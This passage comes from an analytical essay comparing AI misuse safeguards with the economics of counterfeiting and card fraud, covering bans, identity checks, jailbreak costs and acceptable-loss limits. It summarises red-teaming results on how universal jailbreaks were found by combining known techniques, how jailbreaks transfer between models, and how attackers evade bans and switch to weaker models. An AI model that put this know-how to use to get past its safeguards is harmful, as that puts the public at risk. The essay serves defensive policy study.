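With s at 0.1 per cent and d at 5 per cent, the attacker has about a 2 per cent chance of succeeding before being banned. Without bans, the same attacker would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding within 1,000 tries, so the bans seem to help a lot.

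Bans help only if the attacker stays banned. An attacker with k accounts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s/(s + d))^k. For 50 accounts this is again 63 per cent, because each account lasts about 20 tries on average, which gives the attacker roughly 1,000 tries. If new accounts are free, bans hardly change the result, though the attacker has to spend some time signing up.

The table keeps s at 0.1 per cent and varies the other two numbers.

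| Chance of a ban per try | 1 account | 10 accounts | 50 accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 17% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2% | 9.5% |

For an attacker with 50 accounts, raising the detection rate from 5 to 50 per cent reduces the chance of success from 63 to 9.5 per cent. Limiting the attacker to three accounts, with detection still at 5 per cent, reduces it to about 6 per cent. The easier option will depend on the developer, but catching half of all attempts without banning many honest users looks very hard to me.

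Slow bans also help attackers. If an attacker makes another 100 tries while the developer reviews a suspicious one, the chance of success with a single account rises from 2 to about 11 per cent. The model also leaves out learning, so an attacker who works out from each ban what to avoid will do better than the table suggests. An attacker who arrives with a working jailbreak may need only one try.

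### What identity checks add

An identity check makes it harder to replace a banned account. It also gives the police a name, so a ban can lead to prosecution. In Becker's terms, this raises both the chance of conviction and the punishment. Attackers who do not fear prison still need a new identity for each new account.

Cheaper measures can provide part of this benefit. In early November 2026 OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could share a device or a payment card, according to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. An attacker then needs more phones and cards, which are easier to get than passports. Attackers can get around a stricter check by using stolen documents, willing friends or resellers. If a developer verifies only the reseller, the reseller's customers stay anonymous.

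The strict version is demanding for honest users. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users who have to verify their identity need a physical, unexpired, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept scans, student cards or digital driving licences. People whose only documents are expired or temporary can therefore lose access without having done anything wrong.

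Identity checks also reduce users' privacy. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic can view them when needed, for instance to review an appeal, and may have to disclose them in response to a valid legal demand. People discuss illnesses, marriages and politics with these models, and some would say less, or go elsewhere, if their passport were attached to the account. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reports that some users are unhappy about sharing their data with Persona.

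Anthropic told Business Insider that it asks for identity verification only in a small number of cases where activity looks fraudulent or abusive. This spares most users, but an attacker's new account can go unchecked until it does something suspicious. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of being detected, the attacker gets about 20 tries per account on average. Checking everyone at sign-up would prevent this, but it would require collecting identity documents from a very large number of harmless people. A reasonable compromise is to require verification before the first use of the few capabilities that could do serious damage, and leave the rest of the model open to people who prefer not to show identification.

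## Attacker cost: making an attack not worth attempting

Identity checks also make an attack more expensive, and many of a banknote's security features work the same way. A watermark makes a convincing fake slower and more expensive to produce, even though it doesn't catch anyone. An attacker motivated by money will give up once an attack costs more than it is likely to bring in.

### How a counterfeiter breaks even

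*The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) models this idea with two groups, the people who forge notes and the people who check them.

Everyone offered a note decides how much effort to put into checking it. More effort raises the chance of spotting a fake, which Quercioli and Smith call the verification rate, v. A careless person loses money only if the note is fake, they miss it, and the next person catches it. Checking is therefore more worthwhile when fakes are common, when the note is valuable, and when other people are careful, because they are more likely to refuse a fake that the first person missed.

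Counterfeiters decide whether to enter the business and how good to make their fakes. Better fakes cost more to make but fool more people. The chance of catching a fake, v, rises with the checkers' effort and falls with the quality of the fake, q.

Let Δ be the face value of the note, x the number of notes a counterfeiter expects to print, and f(v) the share of them that get into circulation. Production costs c(q), and ℓ is the expected punishment, expressed as a sum of money. Anyone can take up counterfeiting. If it were profitable, more people would do it, fakes would become more common and everyone would check harder, until the profit disappeared:

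Δ × x × f(v) − c(q) − ℓ = 0

In other words, the share of fakes that pass equals the cost per fake divided by its face value.

Suppose a counterfeiter spends $2,000 printing 1,000 fake $20 notes and faces an expected punishment equivalent to a $3,000 loss. Each note costs $5 in total, so the counterfeiter breaks even if a quarter of them pass. Nobody would forge $1 notes on these terms, because the expected punishment alone comes to $3 a note.

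If the notes were $100 fakes of the same quality, the counterfeiter would break even with only 5 per cent passing. That would attract more counterfeiters, so people would check $100 notes much more closely. Closer checking makes quality worth paying for, since crude fakes fail almost every time. If the counterfeiter spends another $15,000 on better paper and printing, the cost rises to $20 a note and the break-even share to 20 per cent. Quercioli and Smith prove that quality and checking both rise with the value of the note. Checking effort rises proportionately faster than quality, so a smaller share of high-value fakes gets through.

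The model also predicts that making notes easier to check and punishing counterfeiters more harshly both reduce counterfeiting. In the model, harsher punishment also makes people check notes less carefully, because they have less to fear from counterfeits.

Economists do not all agree on how the cost of checking affects counterfeiting. *Counterfeit Quality and Verification in a Monetary Exchange* (Fung and Shao, 2011), written for the Bank of Canada, presents a different model, in which more expensive checking tends to reduce counterfeiting because sellers who face high checking costs stay out of the market unless enough buyers are using genuine money. That result depends on sellers being free to stay out, and few supermarkets can do so. In both models, cheap production encourages counterfeiting.

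### What scanners and coloured notes did

Quercioli and Smith compared their model with US Secret Service records of about 5.6 million seized and 8.5 million passed notes from 1995 to 2004, along with totals for other years. From 1970 to 1985, the authorities seized about 90 per cent of known counterfeit money before it entered circulation, but from 2000 to 2007 they seized only about 20 per cent.

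The fastest part of this change came as scanners and colour printers became cheap. Between 1995 and 1998, the ratio of seized to passed notes fell by 80 per cent for the $5, $10 and $20. Leaving aside fakes from Colombia, digital equipment produced 14 per cent of passed counterfeit $20 notes in 1995 and 98 per cent in 2004. For $100 notes the share rose only from 12 to 55 per cent, which fits the prediction that counterfeiters spend more on higher-value notes.

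In the model, when good fakes become cheaper to make, counterfeiters make fakes that more people accept. Part of the fall in seizures also has a simpler explanation. According to the National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006), the predecessor of its 2007 report on banknotes, counterfeiters inside the United States tend not to stockpile. Someone who prints only a few notes at a time leaves the police little to seize. Either way, the new equipment helped counterfeiters more than it helped the police, and after 1970 passed counterfeits rose by about 75 per cent relative to the currency in circulation.

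The break-even equation also gives a rough estimate of the attacker's costs. Multiplying a note's face value by the share of fakes that pass gives the average cost of a fake, which Quercioli and Smith treat as a ceiling on its street price. For the United States, they calculate ceilings of $9.30 for a fake $20 and $35.70 for a fake $100. An official at the Bank of Canada told them the predicted prices were realistic. Nobody can do the same calculation for AI misuse, because nobody knows how many attacks succeeded.

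Canada provides the clearest case of a design change that raised counterfeiters' costs. In the 1970s it introduced multicoloured notes, one denomination at a time. The rate of passed counterfeits fell by 99 per cent for the $5, $10 and $20, by 98 per cent for the $50 and by 93 per cent for the $100. Shopkeepers could easily see the colours, and forging them required printing technology that few people had.

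The effect was temporary. Fung and Shao report that counterfeiting in Canada rose from well below 100 parts per million for most of the 1990s to almost 500 in 2004. It fell after the Bank of Canada issued notes that were harder to copy, withdrew older ones, and encouraged retailers to check notes and prosecutors to act against counterfeiting. Because the bank did these things at about the same time, we can't tell from the fall how much the new notes contributed.

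### Whom a copier block stops

The same safeguard can be prohibitive for one attacker and irrelevant to another. The National Research Council divides counterfeiters into five classes:

- Primitive counterfeiters alter notes by hand, for instance by pasting the numbers from a $100 note onto a $10.
- Opportunists, whose median age is perhaps 18, print a few notes at a time on home or office equipment.
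- Petty criminals use similar equipment but add better paper and inks, and keep at it for longer.
- Professional criminals use printing presses and distribute large quantities through criminal networks.
- State-sponsored counterfeiters can make their own paper and inks and copy the government's printing process.

By international agreement, commercial colour printers detect certain features of major currencies and block their printing. Image-editing software and some scanners contain similar blocks. The council's committee had no doubt that these deter casual counterfeiting, but warned that a determined hacker could get round them. A state with its own presses does not need a copier. The committee rated watermarks similarly, as a strong deterrent to the first two classes and a weak one to professionals and states.

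The blocks only partly worked, even against amateurs. The committee noted that amateur counterfeiting had grown substantially despite the security features. It attributed this to shops still accepting obvious fakes, which meant that even bad copies could be worth making.

Professionals and states are vulnerable in a different way, because they print in bulk and have to store notes where the police can find them. The Secret Service's figures for 2005, grouped by type of counterfeiter, show the difference.

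| Source of the counterfeits | Passed | Seized | Share seized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opportunists and petty criminals | $31.4 million | $7.4 million | 19% |
| Professional criminals | $24.3 million | $22.1 million | 48% |
| States | $5.3 million | $5.6 million | 51% |

These shares cover only detected counterfeits, so they may under-represent the best fakes. Still, police work appears to reach the attackers least deterred by note design and copier blocks.

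Refusal training resembles the block that stops photocopiers from copying banknotes. It stops people who would ask a dangerous question on impulse and give up when the model declines. A persistent attacker will look for a jailbreak, and a government that can build its own model does not need to. A developer that gives a single figure for attacker cost therefore has to say which kind of attacker it applies to.

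The analogy with counterfeit money fails once an attack has succeeded. The National Research Council compares two imaginary security features. One is easy to imitate but also easy to check, so it prevents 10 per cent of counterfeit production and 90 per cent of attempts to pass a fake. The other is hard to imitate and hard to check, so it prevents 90 per cent of production and 10 per cent of attempts to pass a fake. A simple model of how notes circulate suggests that the first feature leaves a third as much counterfeit money in circulation as the second. It works better because a fake has to pass repeatedly, and every new holder gets a chance to catch it. Nobody checks a harmful answer a second time after it has left the developer's system, so AI safeguards have to make the first success difficult.

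### The price of breaking a model

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit, published estimates of how expensive that first success is. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models with 1,500 candidate jailbreaks built by combining 67 known techniques. They assembled 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

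The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. The testers first tried each candidate jailbreak on eight requests in each of these five areas. If it succeeded on at least half the requests in an area, they tried it on 24 more. If it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on a full set of 72. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the full set in at least one area.

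| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-guided candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 6 per cent of the random candidates worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 77 per cent of those the expert chose. The counts are probably too low, because the automated judges missed about a quarter of the successes that human reviewers identified and rarely counted a failure as a success.

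FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what it spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. These averages don't show what an attacker would spend to find just one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for someone who tries candidates one at a time, drops the weak ones after eight requests, and tests each promising one on about 100 to be sure it is reliable. The estimate depends on the price of each request, how often candidates work, and how many of the working ones are near-copies of each other.

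By this method, a universal jailbreak cost between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 in the four areas where random search had found any, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skipped the quick first test would pay several times as much. The choice of method also changed which area looked weakest. Cyberattacks were Grok 4.5's cheapest area by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of the four by the second method, at $206. The ranking of the models changed much less than the dollar amounts.

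Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI used the 3/n rule for the two models that did not break. They assumed about three successes in a test of the same size and calculated that the search would cost $14,200 at that rate. They are 95 per cent confident that finding a universal jailbreak in this way, if one exists, would cost at least that much.

The $14,200 figure depends on the size of the test, so every model that passed would get the same figure. A model that takes $20,000 of searching to break and one that takes $20 million would both score "over $14,200". Testing ten times as many candidates without a success would raise the bound about tenfold, but it would also cost about ten times as much.

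Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, so Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored "over $14,200" there. This is encouraging, since biology includes some of the worst possible outcomes. But the automated judges did worst on biology, where they missed a third of the real successes.

All of these prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. An attacker without it would also have to spend time building it or pay somebody else to. On the other hand, the tests left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which cost more to run but can work better against strong safeguards. FAR.AI also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate or would really help an attacker, so a cheap jailbreak can still produce bad advice.

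The attacker's time may be the larger expense. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Davies reports that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. If a skilled attacker's time is worth $100 an hour, the cost rose from about $17 to $700. Testers still broke every system covered in the talk. More capable models were barely harder to jailbreak than less capable ones, and Davies attributes the added time to engineering effort.

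Developers have released newer models since July. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt would break a model's safeguards against chemical misuse at 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. This measure is too different from FAR.AI's to show whether the gap between companies has narrowed, but it does show that a gap remains.

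### A minimum standard

FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard for safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered jailbreak from a specified set, alone or in combination, can reliably obtain practical help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. Developers can meet the standard with defences that competitors have already described publicly and deployed, so a model that fails is easier to break than it needs to be. FAR.AI stresses that passing does not make a model secure, because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks and many kinds of harm.

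This is a useful test of whether a developer is keeping up with the industry, but how expensive an attack ought to be depends on what the attacker stands to gain. If a criminal has a 10 per cent chance of making $50,000 from an AI-assisted break-in, the attempt is worth $5,000 before costs. A $14,200 jailbreak would cost more than the attempt is worth, while a $58 jailbreak would do little to deter the criminal.

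### Attackers can choose another model

A forger who gives up on one currency can switch to another, but the new fakes mainly hurt people who use that other currency. A central bank can so protect its own public by making its notes harder to forge. An AI developer that improves its safeguards protects the public much less, because attackers can switch to another company's model, and a harmful answer is equally dangerous whichever model produced it.

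FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others until they give up, get caught, or find one that is weak enough. On this view, public safety depends heavily on the weakest capable models that attackers can reach.

Suppose a criminal values the help of the best model at $10,000 and the help of a weaker one at $6,000. Jailbreaking the best model costs $14,000 and jailbreaking the weaker one costs $300. The criminal uses the weaker model and comes out $5,700 ahead. Raising the cost of jailbreaking the best model to $140,000 would change nothing, but raising the cost for the weaker one above $6,000 would stop the attack.

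In this example, the safeguards on the best model still keep the criminal from getting $4,000 worth of extra help. Their value shrinks as less protected models catch up with the best one, even if the safeguards stay just as strong.

FAR.AI's own researchers took the easier route when they prepared their tests, getting hundreds of harmful requests and examples of harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model. They rated the requests with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because commercial models often refused. Someone who runs a downloaded model has no account for a developer to ban.

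### Sharing a jailbreak costs almost nothing

In Quercioli and Smith's model, a counterfeiter pays for every batch of notes, and a large batch is more likely to attract the police. A jailbreak is closer to a printing plate that anybody can copy for free. If one person spends $14,200 finding a jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, the cost is about $14 per person.

Sharing a jailbreak carries a risk for attackers, because developers watch public forums too. Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks before testing them, because they expected the original wording to work less well once companies had patched the widely circulated ones. An attacker with a valuable jailbreak therefore has a reason to keep it quiet, much as a counterfeiter has a reason not to pass too many fakes in one town.

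This protection depends on the developer making the repair. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every area tested, and they needed almost no effort to find a jailbreak.

The cost of finding a jailbreak should therefore be considered together with how quickly the developer patches it. If a jailbreak cost $14,200 to find and is patched after ten uses, the average cost per use is $1,420. If it is patched after 10,000 uses, the average is $1.42. The faster patch makes each use a thousand times more expensive, even though the jailbreak is no harder to find.

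A proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, partly accounts for this. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the proposal would grade jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they apply and how easy they are to deploy. Ease of deployment matters most once a jailbreak has spread, because later users did not have to find it themselves.

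### When attacks become cheaper

Scanners made it possible for teenagers to counterfeit money, which had once required a trained printer. AI tools could similarly reduce the skill needed for jailbreaking. FAR.AI's software has already found dozens of universal jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random. A September 2026 podcast, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, describes AI systems trained to attack other models. It also describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models that also worked on leading ones.

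If jailbreaks carry over in this way, an attacker can do most of the searching on a private computer. The developer of the target model then sees only the last few attempts, and is much less likely to ban the attacker before the first success.

In Quercioli and Smith's model, people partly offset cheaper counterfeiting by checking their money more carefully as fakes improve and spread, because anyone who accepts a fake note loses its face value. AI developers may also respond to more misuse, but they bear little of the harm, so a regulator would have to supply some of the incentive that shopkeepers already have.

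An estimate of what it costs to break a model also goes out of date. Quercioli and Smith note that counterfeiting forces the United States to redesign its currency every seven to ten years. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major model release, which is a more realistic schedule for AI, but attack tools can improve between releases too. A developer that relies on a high attacker cost should measure it again whenever a better tool appears, even if the model has not changed.

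## Acceptable loss: how central banks and card networks choose a limit

Defenders also have to spend money to make attacks expensive, for example on new banknotes or on retesting a model after each new attack tool appears. At some point a bank or a developer has to stop spending and accept the misuse that remains. Economists have a simple rule for finding that point, and card companies roughly follow it. The history of Canada's limit on counterfeiting suggests that it was set differently, although the limits central banks publish look like the result of a similar calculation.

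### When another dollar of prevention stops paying

The rule is to keep spending on prevention as long as the next dollar saves more than a dollar of losses. Let x be the amount spent and L(x) the losses that remain. The total cost is x + L(x), and it is lowest where one more dollar of spending cuts losses by exactly one dollar:

−L′(x) = 1

Suppose a card issuer would lose $20 million a year to fraud if it did nothing, and each $1 million it spends on prevention halves the remaining fraud.

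| Spending on prevention | Fraud remaining | Saved by the last million | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $20 million | – | $20 million |
| $1 million | $10 million | $10 million | $11 million |
| $2 million | $5 million | $5 million | $7 million |
| $3 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $5.5 million |
| $4 million | $1.25 million | $1.25 million | $5.25 million |
| $5 million | $0.63 million | $0.63 million | $5.63 million |

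Spending a fifth million would save only about $625,000, so the issuer should stop at $4 million and accept $1.25 million of fraud. If thieves became twice as active and the starting loss were $40 million, the fifth million would be worth spending, and the issuer would again end up with $1.25 million of fraud.

McKenzie argues in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* that an online business should tolerate some fraud. A fraud director who promised zero fraud would be as foolish as a marketing director who promised to spend nothing on marketing. Much of the cost of preventing fraud is lost sales. Asking for a billing address helps to catch stolen cards, but almost every extra field on a checkout form makes some customers give up. A shop that required a handshake before each purchase could keep out nearly all foreign gangs, but it would also lose most of its honest customers. A shop that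 lets people buy without opening an account accepts more fraud in return for more sales.

In *A Chip Off the Old Block or a New Direction*, the law professors Cooper and Zywicki (2017) reach the same conclusion about the card system as a whole. They argue that a card system with no fraud would be so slow and expensive that consumers would be worse off. They describe a trade-off between security and friction (delays, equipment costs and wrongly declined payments). People notice friction quickly because paying is not why they go to a shop.

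### Why profit margins change the answer

McKenzie observes that businesses with high profit margins put up with more fraud than businesses with low ones. A short calculation shows why. A shop receives an order for $100 of goods, and there is a chance q that the card is stolen. If the order is genuine, the shop makes a profit of m dollars. If the card is stolen, the shop loses goods that cost it 100 − m dollars. Accepting the order pays when:

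(1 − q) × m > q × (100 − m)

This simplifies to q < m/100. The shop should accept any order whose chance of fraud is lower than its profit margin.

A shop that sells phones at a 5 per cent margin should therefore refuse an order with a 6 per cent chance of being fraudulent. A video game company with a 90 per cent margin should accept an order that is probably fraudulent, because giving a thief a copy of the game costs it little. The formula leaves out the fees and penalties that follow a disputed payment, so real companies are more careful. McKenzie describes sellers of phones and game consoles holding first-time orders until someone has spoken to the buyer, which a streaming service would not do.

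Shops that take cash are often in the phone seller's position. The Bank of Canada's *Affidavit regarding the prevalence and impact of counterfeiting in Canada* (2025) puts the average margin of Canadian food and drink shops at about 5 per cent. A grocer who accepts one fake C$100 note has to sell about C$2,000 of goods to make up for it.

AI developers are closer to the video game company. One more answer costs very little, so a developer loses almost nothing directly when the answer goes to a criminal. A developer that considered only its own revenue and computing costs would answer nearly every request. Its reputation, the law and the views of its staff are all reasons to refuse more requests, but the developer could not easily put a price on any of them in the formula.

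### What the rule takes for granted

The rule works well when losses have an upper limit and somebody records them, and when whoever sets the prevention budget also bears the losses or insures against them. Card fraud meets these conditions fairly well. A thief cannot spend more than the card allows, and cardholders report most of the fraud they notice.

The losses also fall on businesses that can do something about them. McKenzie notes that American regulation limits the cardholder's share to $50 and that banks nearly always waive even that. Chargebacks pass most of the loss to merchants, who treat it as a cost of business, like rent and salaries. McKenzie estimates that this kind of fraud totals $10 billion to $20 billion a year worldwide, and lawyers and courts almost never get involved.

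McKenzie also raises the main objection to leaving such decisions to private companies, which is that some of them can spend "other people's risk budgets". If a bank opens an account for an impostor after a quick check, the bank may lose some money, but the person whose name the impostor used may spend months clearing up the fraud. The bank has little reason to consider that harm when deciding how carefully to check.

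Suppose the card issuer in the example bears only a quarter of the fraud losses and others bear the rest. The first million dollars it spends on prevention now saves it $2.5 million, the second $1.25 million, and the third only $625,000. The issuer applies the rule correctly but counts only its own losses, so it stops at $2 million and leaves $5 million of fraud, four times as much as before. The total cost to everyone rises from $5.25 million to $7 million.

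Cooper and Zywicki mostly set this problem aside. They assume, as a first approximation, that a card network will choose the same precautions as a planner acting for all of society, and will write them into its contracts with banks and shops. A network has a reason to do this, since it earns nothing if shops or cardholders leave. But the paper's account of data breaches at American retailers shows that the contracts did not always work. The hardware chain Home Depot owned software that could have encrypted its customers' data but left it unused even after two small breaches, and hackers then stole about 56 million card numbers. Thieves can use such numbers at any shop, so Home Depot would have borne only part of the losses from the resulting fraud.

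AI misuse does not fit the conditions well. Developers cannot count the harmful answers that nobody notices, other people bear most of the harm, and nothing caps the worst losses the way a credit limit caps losses on a card. The rule can still help with more ordinary misuse, such as writing scam emails, where victims' financial losses could at least be estimated.

### Canada's limit falls from 100 to 30

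A central bank bears even less of the direct loss than a card issuer does, so when it sets a limit on counterfeiting, it is mainly deciding how much other people may lose. According to the Bank of Canada, no central bank in the world compensates people who accept a counterfeit note. Prevention does cost the government money, because it reduces the profit on banknotes that the bank passes on.

The Bank of Canada published its goals for limiting counterfeiting as well as its results. Counterfeiting in Canada peaked in 2004, when 552,700 fake notes with a total face value of C$12.9 million were found in circulation. The Bank's *Annual Report 2006* gives a rate of 326 counterfeits per million genuine notes in 2005 and 221 in 2006. It attributes the fall mainly to a more secure series of notes and to police work against several counterfeiting operations.

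*Moving Forward* (2006), the bank's plan for 2007 to 2009, then set a goal of bringing counterfeiting below "a clearly defined threshold" of 100 fakes per million notes by 2009. The next plan, *Achieving Excellence Together* (2009), lowered the threshold to 50. By 2013 it was 30, according to the Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2013* (2014).

| Year | Fakes passed per million genuine notes | The bank's goal |
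| --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | 221 | under 100 by 2009 |
| 2013 | 29 | under 30 |
| 2014 | 36 | under 30 |
| 2021 | 7 | under 30 |
| 2024 | 9 | under 30 |
| 2025 | about 17 (estimate) | under 30 |

The bank only just met its goal in 2013, and nearly all the counterfeiting involved older paper notes. The rate for the new plastic (polymer) notes was below 1 per million. In 2014 counterfeiting exceeded the limit. Police figures in the RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency* show that 71 per cent of the fakes passed that year were C$20 notes. The total fell by almost three-quarters the next year.

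The 2024 figure of 9 per million comes from the Bank of Canada's *Currency*, a review of that year's work. The 2025 figure of about 17 per million is an estimate that assumes the number of genuine notes stayed about the same. The RCMP, Canada's national police force, counted 42,204 passed fakes in 2025, up from 22,478 the year before.

That is still well within the limit, but other figures from the same statistics are more worrying. Police seized 154,622 fakes in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. Of the fakes police recorded in 2025, 121,438 were made on offset presses, which professional printers use, compared with 65 in 2015. Seized notes don't count towards the limit of 30, so professional counterfeiting could grow a lot before the bank missed its goal, provided the police kept finding the notes first.

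### Did anybody calculate the 30?

The Bank of Canada does not appear to have published a calculation that leads to 30, or to the earlier figures of 100 and 50. The plan that set the goal at 50 also listed the links between policy, counterfeiting and confidence as a subject for long-term economic research, so the bank chose that goal before it had established how the level of counterfeiting affected confidence.

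The goals look more like performance targets. The bank set each one to improve on recent results, and tightened them as counterfeiting fell. *Counterfeit currency* (Schroeder and Scott-Doornink, 2023) calls the goal of 30 a "maximum target", which conflates a level to aim for with a level not to exceed. A developer could likewise announce a miss-rate limit each year that was slightly stricter than its last result. This would encourage progress, but it would not show whether the remaining misuse was acceptable.

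Mark Carney gave a different reason for keeping the rate low shortly before he became the bank's governor. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, he said that the bank had spent too little on its notes in the previous decade and that counterfeiting had reached "unacceptably high levels" partly as a result. He compared counterfeiting to inflation, which is very hard to bring down once it is out of control. If that is right, a central bank should spend more on prevention than this year's losses would justify, because prevention also avoids the cost of a long recovery. Carney promised to drive counterfeiting "all the way down" but did not say what level would be low enough.

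Based on the 2024 figures, a limit of 30 would allow about 75,000 passed fakes a year. At the average face value of the fakes passed in 2025, about C$58, the public would lose a little over C$4 million a year. For comparison, the Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2025* budgets C$62 million to produce banknotes in 2026.

The savings in face value are small next to the cost of prevention. The Bank of Canada spent close to C$20 million developing its polymer notes, and banks, shops and the owners of vending and gambling machines spent an estimated C$100 million adapting their equipment. Even if the polymer notes had caused the entire fall in passed fakes, from C$12.9 million in 2004 to about C$0.7 million in 2015, the savings would take about ten years to cover that C$120 million. The true period would be much longer, because counterfeiting had already fallen a long way before the first polymer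 note appeared in 2011.

The polymer notes may have been a good investment for their durability alone, even without less counterfeiting. Each one cost 23 cents to make, compared with 10 cents for a paper note, but it lasts about four times as long. That works out at under 6 cents for each paper note it replaces.

### Putting a price on confidence

Counterfeiting costs more than the face value of the fake notes. The Reserve Bank of Australia's study divides the social costs into the transfer of wealth from victims to counterfeiters, the cost of prevention, and the loss of confidence in cash. The transfer is the easiest to count, but it is the least like an ordinary cost because the counterfeiter gains what the victim loses. Prevention uses labour and materials that people could have used elsewhere. When people lose confidence in cash, they refuse it or switch to ways of paying that suit them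 less.

One scenario modelled in the Australian study would cost about A$7 million. A central bank can use an estimate like this to work out what a new security feature is worth. A feature that cut the chance of such a scenario from 10 to 5 per cent a year would be worth A$350,000 a year, plus the savings from any fakes it prevented in normal times.

Canada has some direct evidence of lost confidence. In 2001 a counterfeiting operation in Windsor, Ontario, put 70,000 fake C$100 notes into circulation. At the peak there were about 400 fakes per million genuine C$100 notes. Soon after the news broke, a survey found that about 15 per cent of retailers between Windsor and Montréal had put up signs refusing C$50 or C$100 notes. After a second wave of fake C$100 notes in 2008, about 7 per cent of retailers in Toronto and 8 per cent in Montréal did so.

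Those shops were turning away roughly 2,500 genuine C$100 notes for every fake, even at the height of the Windsor operation. A shop with a 5 per cent margin might still find this sensible if customers could easily pay another way. But for the public, a few fakes had made many genuine notes less useful.

The Bank of Canada wrote its affidavit for courts that are sentencing counterfeiters, so it had good reason to choose the most damaging episodes. Those episodes still show that a national average is a poor guide to confidence. By Chant's count, the rate for all Canadian notes was about 129 per million in 2001, far below the rate in 2005, but the fakes were concentrated in one denomination and were in the news. In 2024, when the rate was 9 per million, more than 95 per cent of Canadians in a Bank of Canada survey said they were confident that the notes in circulation were genuine. This evidence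 does not show whether confidence would be noticeably worse at 50 per million than at 30.

The bank has at times acted in line with the economic rule. *Building on Excellence* (2012), its plan for 2013 to 2015, aimed for bank-wide net savings of C$17 million a year. Some of the savings were to come from reorganising its currency work now that counterfeiting was lower and notes lasted longer. But cutting back has risks. The 2009 plan had warned that success made it harder to persuade shops to check notes and police to treat counterfeiting as a priority.

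### A euro note and a pound coin

The euro's counterfeiting rate fell from 18 per million in 2024 to 14 in 2025, according to Currency News. The 2025 rate is about half of Canada's limit and slightly below Canada's estimated rate for the same year. Rates vary considerably between euro countries, so shopkeepers in some of them face a higher risk than the average suggests.

About 80 per cent of the fakes authorities withdrew were €20 and €50 notes, according to The Brussels Times' *Counterfeit euro cases drop to record low, but vigilance urged by ECB*. Those notes had a total face value of about €14 million. European card fraud came to €1.3 billion in 2024. Europeans put up with far more card fraud than counterfeiting, measured in money. One reason is that a cardholder can usually get a refund while the holder of a fake note cannot, so the same loss damages trust in cards less than trust in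 cash.

Britain's old one-pound coin suggests that confidence in money does not always depend on keeping fakes rare. Shops and their customers went on using the coin even though, by the time the government replaced it in 2017, the Royal Mint's surveys suggested that around 3 per cent of the coins were fake. That is 30,000 per million, a thousand times Canada's limit for notes.

Nobody could lose more than a pound on a fake pound coin, and checking each coin would have taken more time than it was worth. Most holders lost nothing, because they spent the fake without noticing and the next person accepted it. In Quercioli and Smith's terms, people checked so little that even a one-pound forgery could be profitable. If C$100 notes had been counterfeited at the same rate, they would probably have become useless.

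The government still had good reason to act, because about 3 per cent of the roughly 1.5 billion £1 coins in circulation were fake, with a total face value of about £45 million. The new coin had twelve sides and two metals, which made it much harder to copy, and the old one stopped being legal tender in October 2017. Public acceptance had allowed the problem to grow for years, so the government could not have used it to set a limit. User satisfaction with an AI model has a similar weakness, since users can be happy with a model that also helps criminals.

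### Limits written into card rules

Central banks mostly set limits for themselves. In the card industry, regulators and networks set limits for other companies, which face consequences if they exceed them.

European Union law normally requires strong authentication for online payments, which means the customer has to prove their identity in two different ways, for instance with a password and a code sent to their phone. The extra step stops many thieves, but it also annoys many customers. Technical standards that the European Commission adopted in November 2017 let a payment company skip it for a payment that looks low-risk, provided the company's own fraud rate is within a limit that depends on the size of the payment.

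| Payment up to | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for credit transfers | Card fraud per payment at the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% | 13 cents |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% | 15 cents |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 5 cents |

The last column multiplies the largest payment in each band by its ceiling. Keeping the expected loss per payment constant would mean halving the ceiling each time the amount doubled. The EU roughly did this between €100 and €250. At €500 the ceiling is three times stricter than this rule would make it, and payments above €500 can't use this exemption at all. The standards therefore limit large losses more tightly than a constant expected loss would require. An AI regulator could similarly demand a much lower miss rate for help with weapons than for help with petty fraud.

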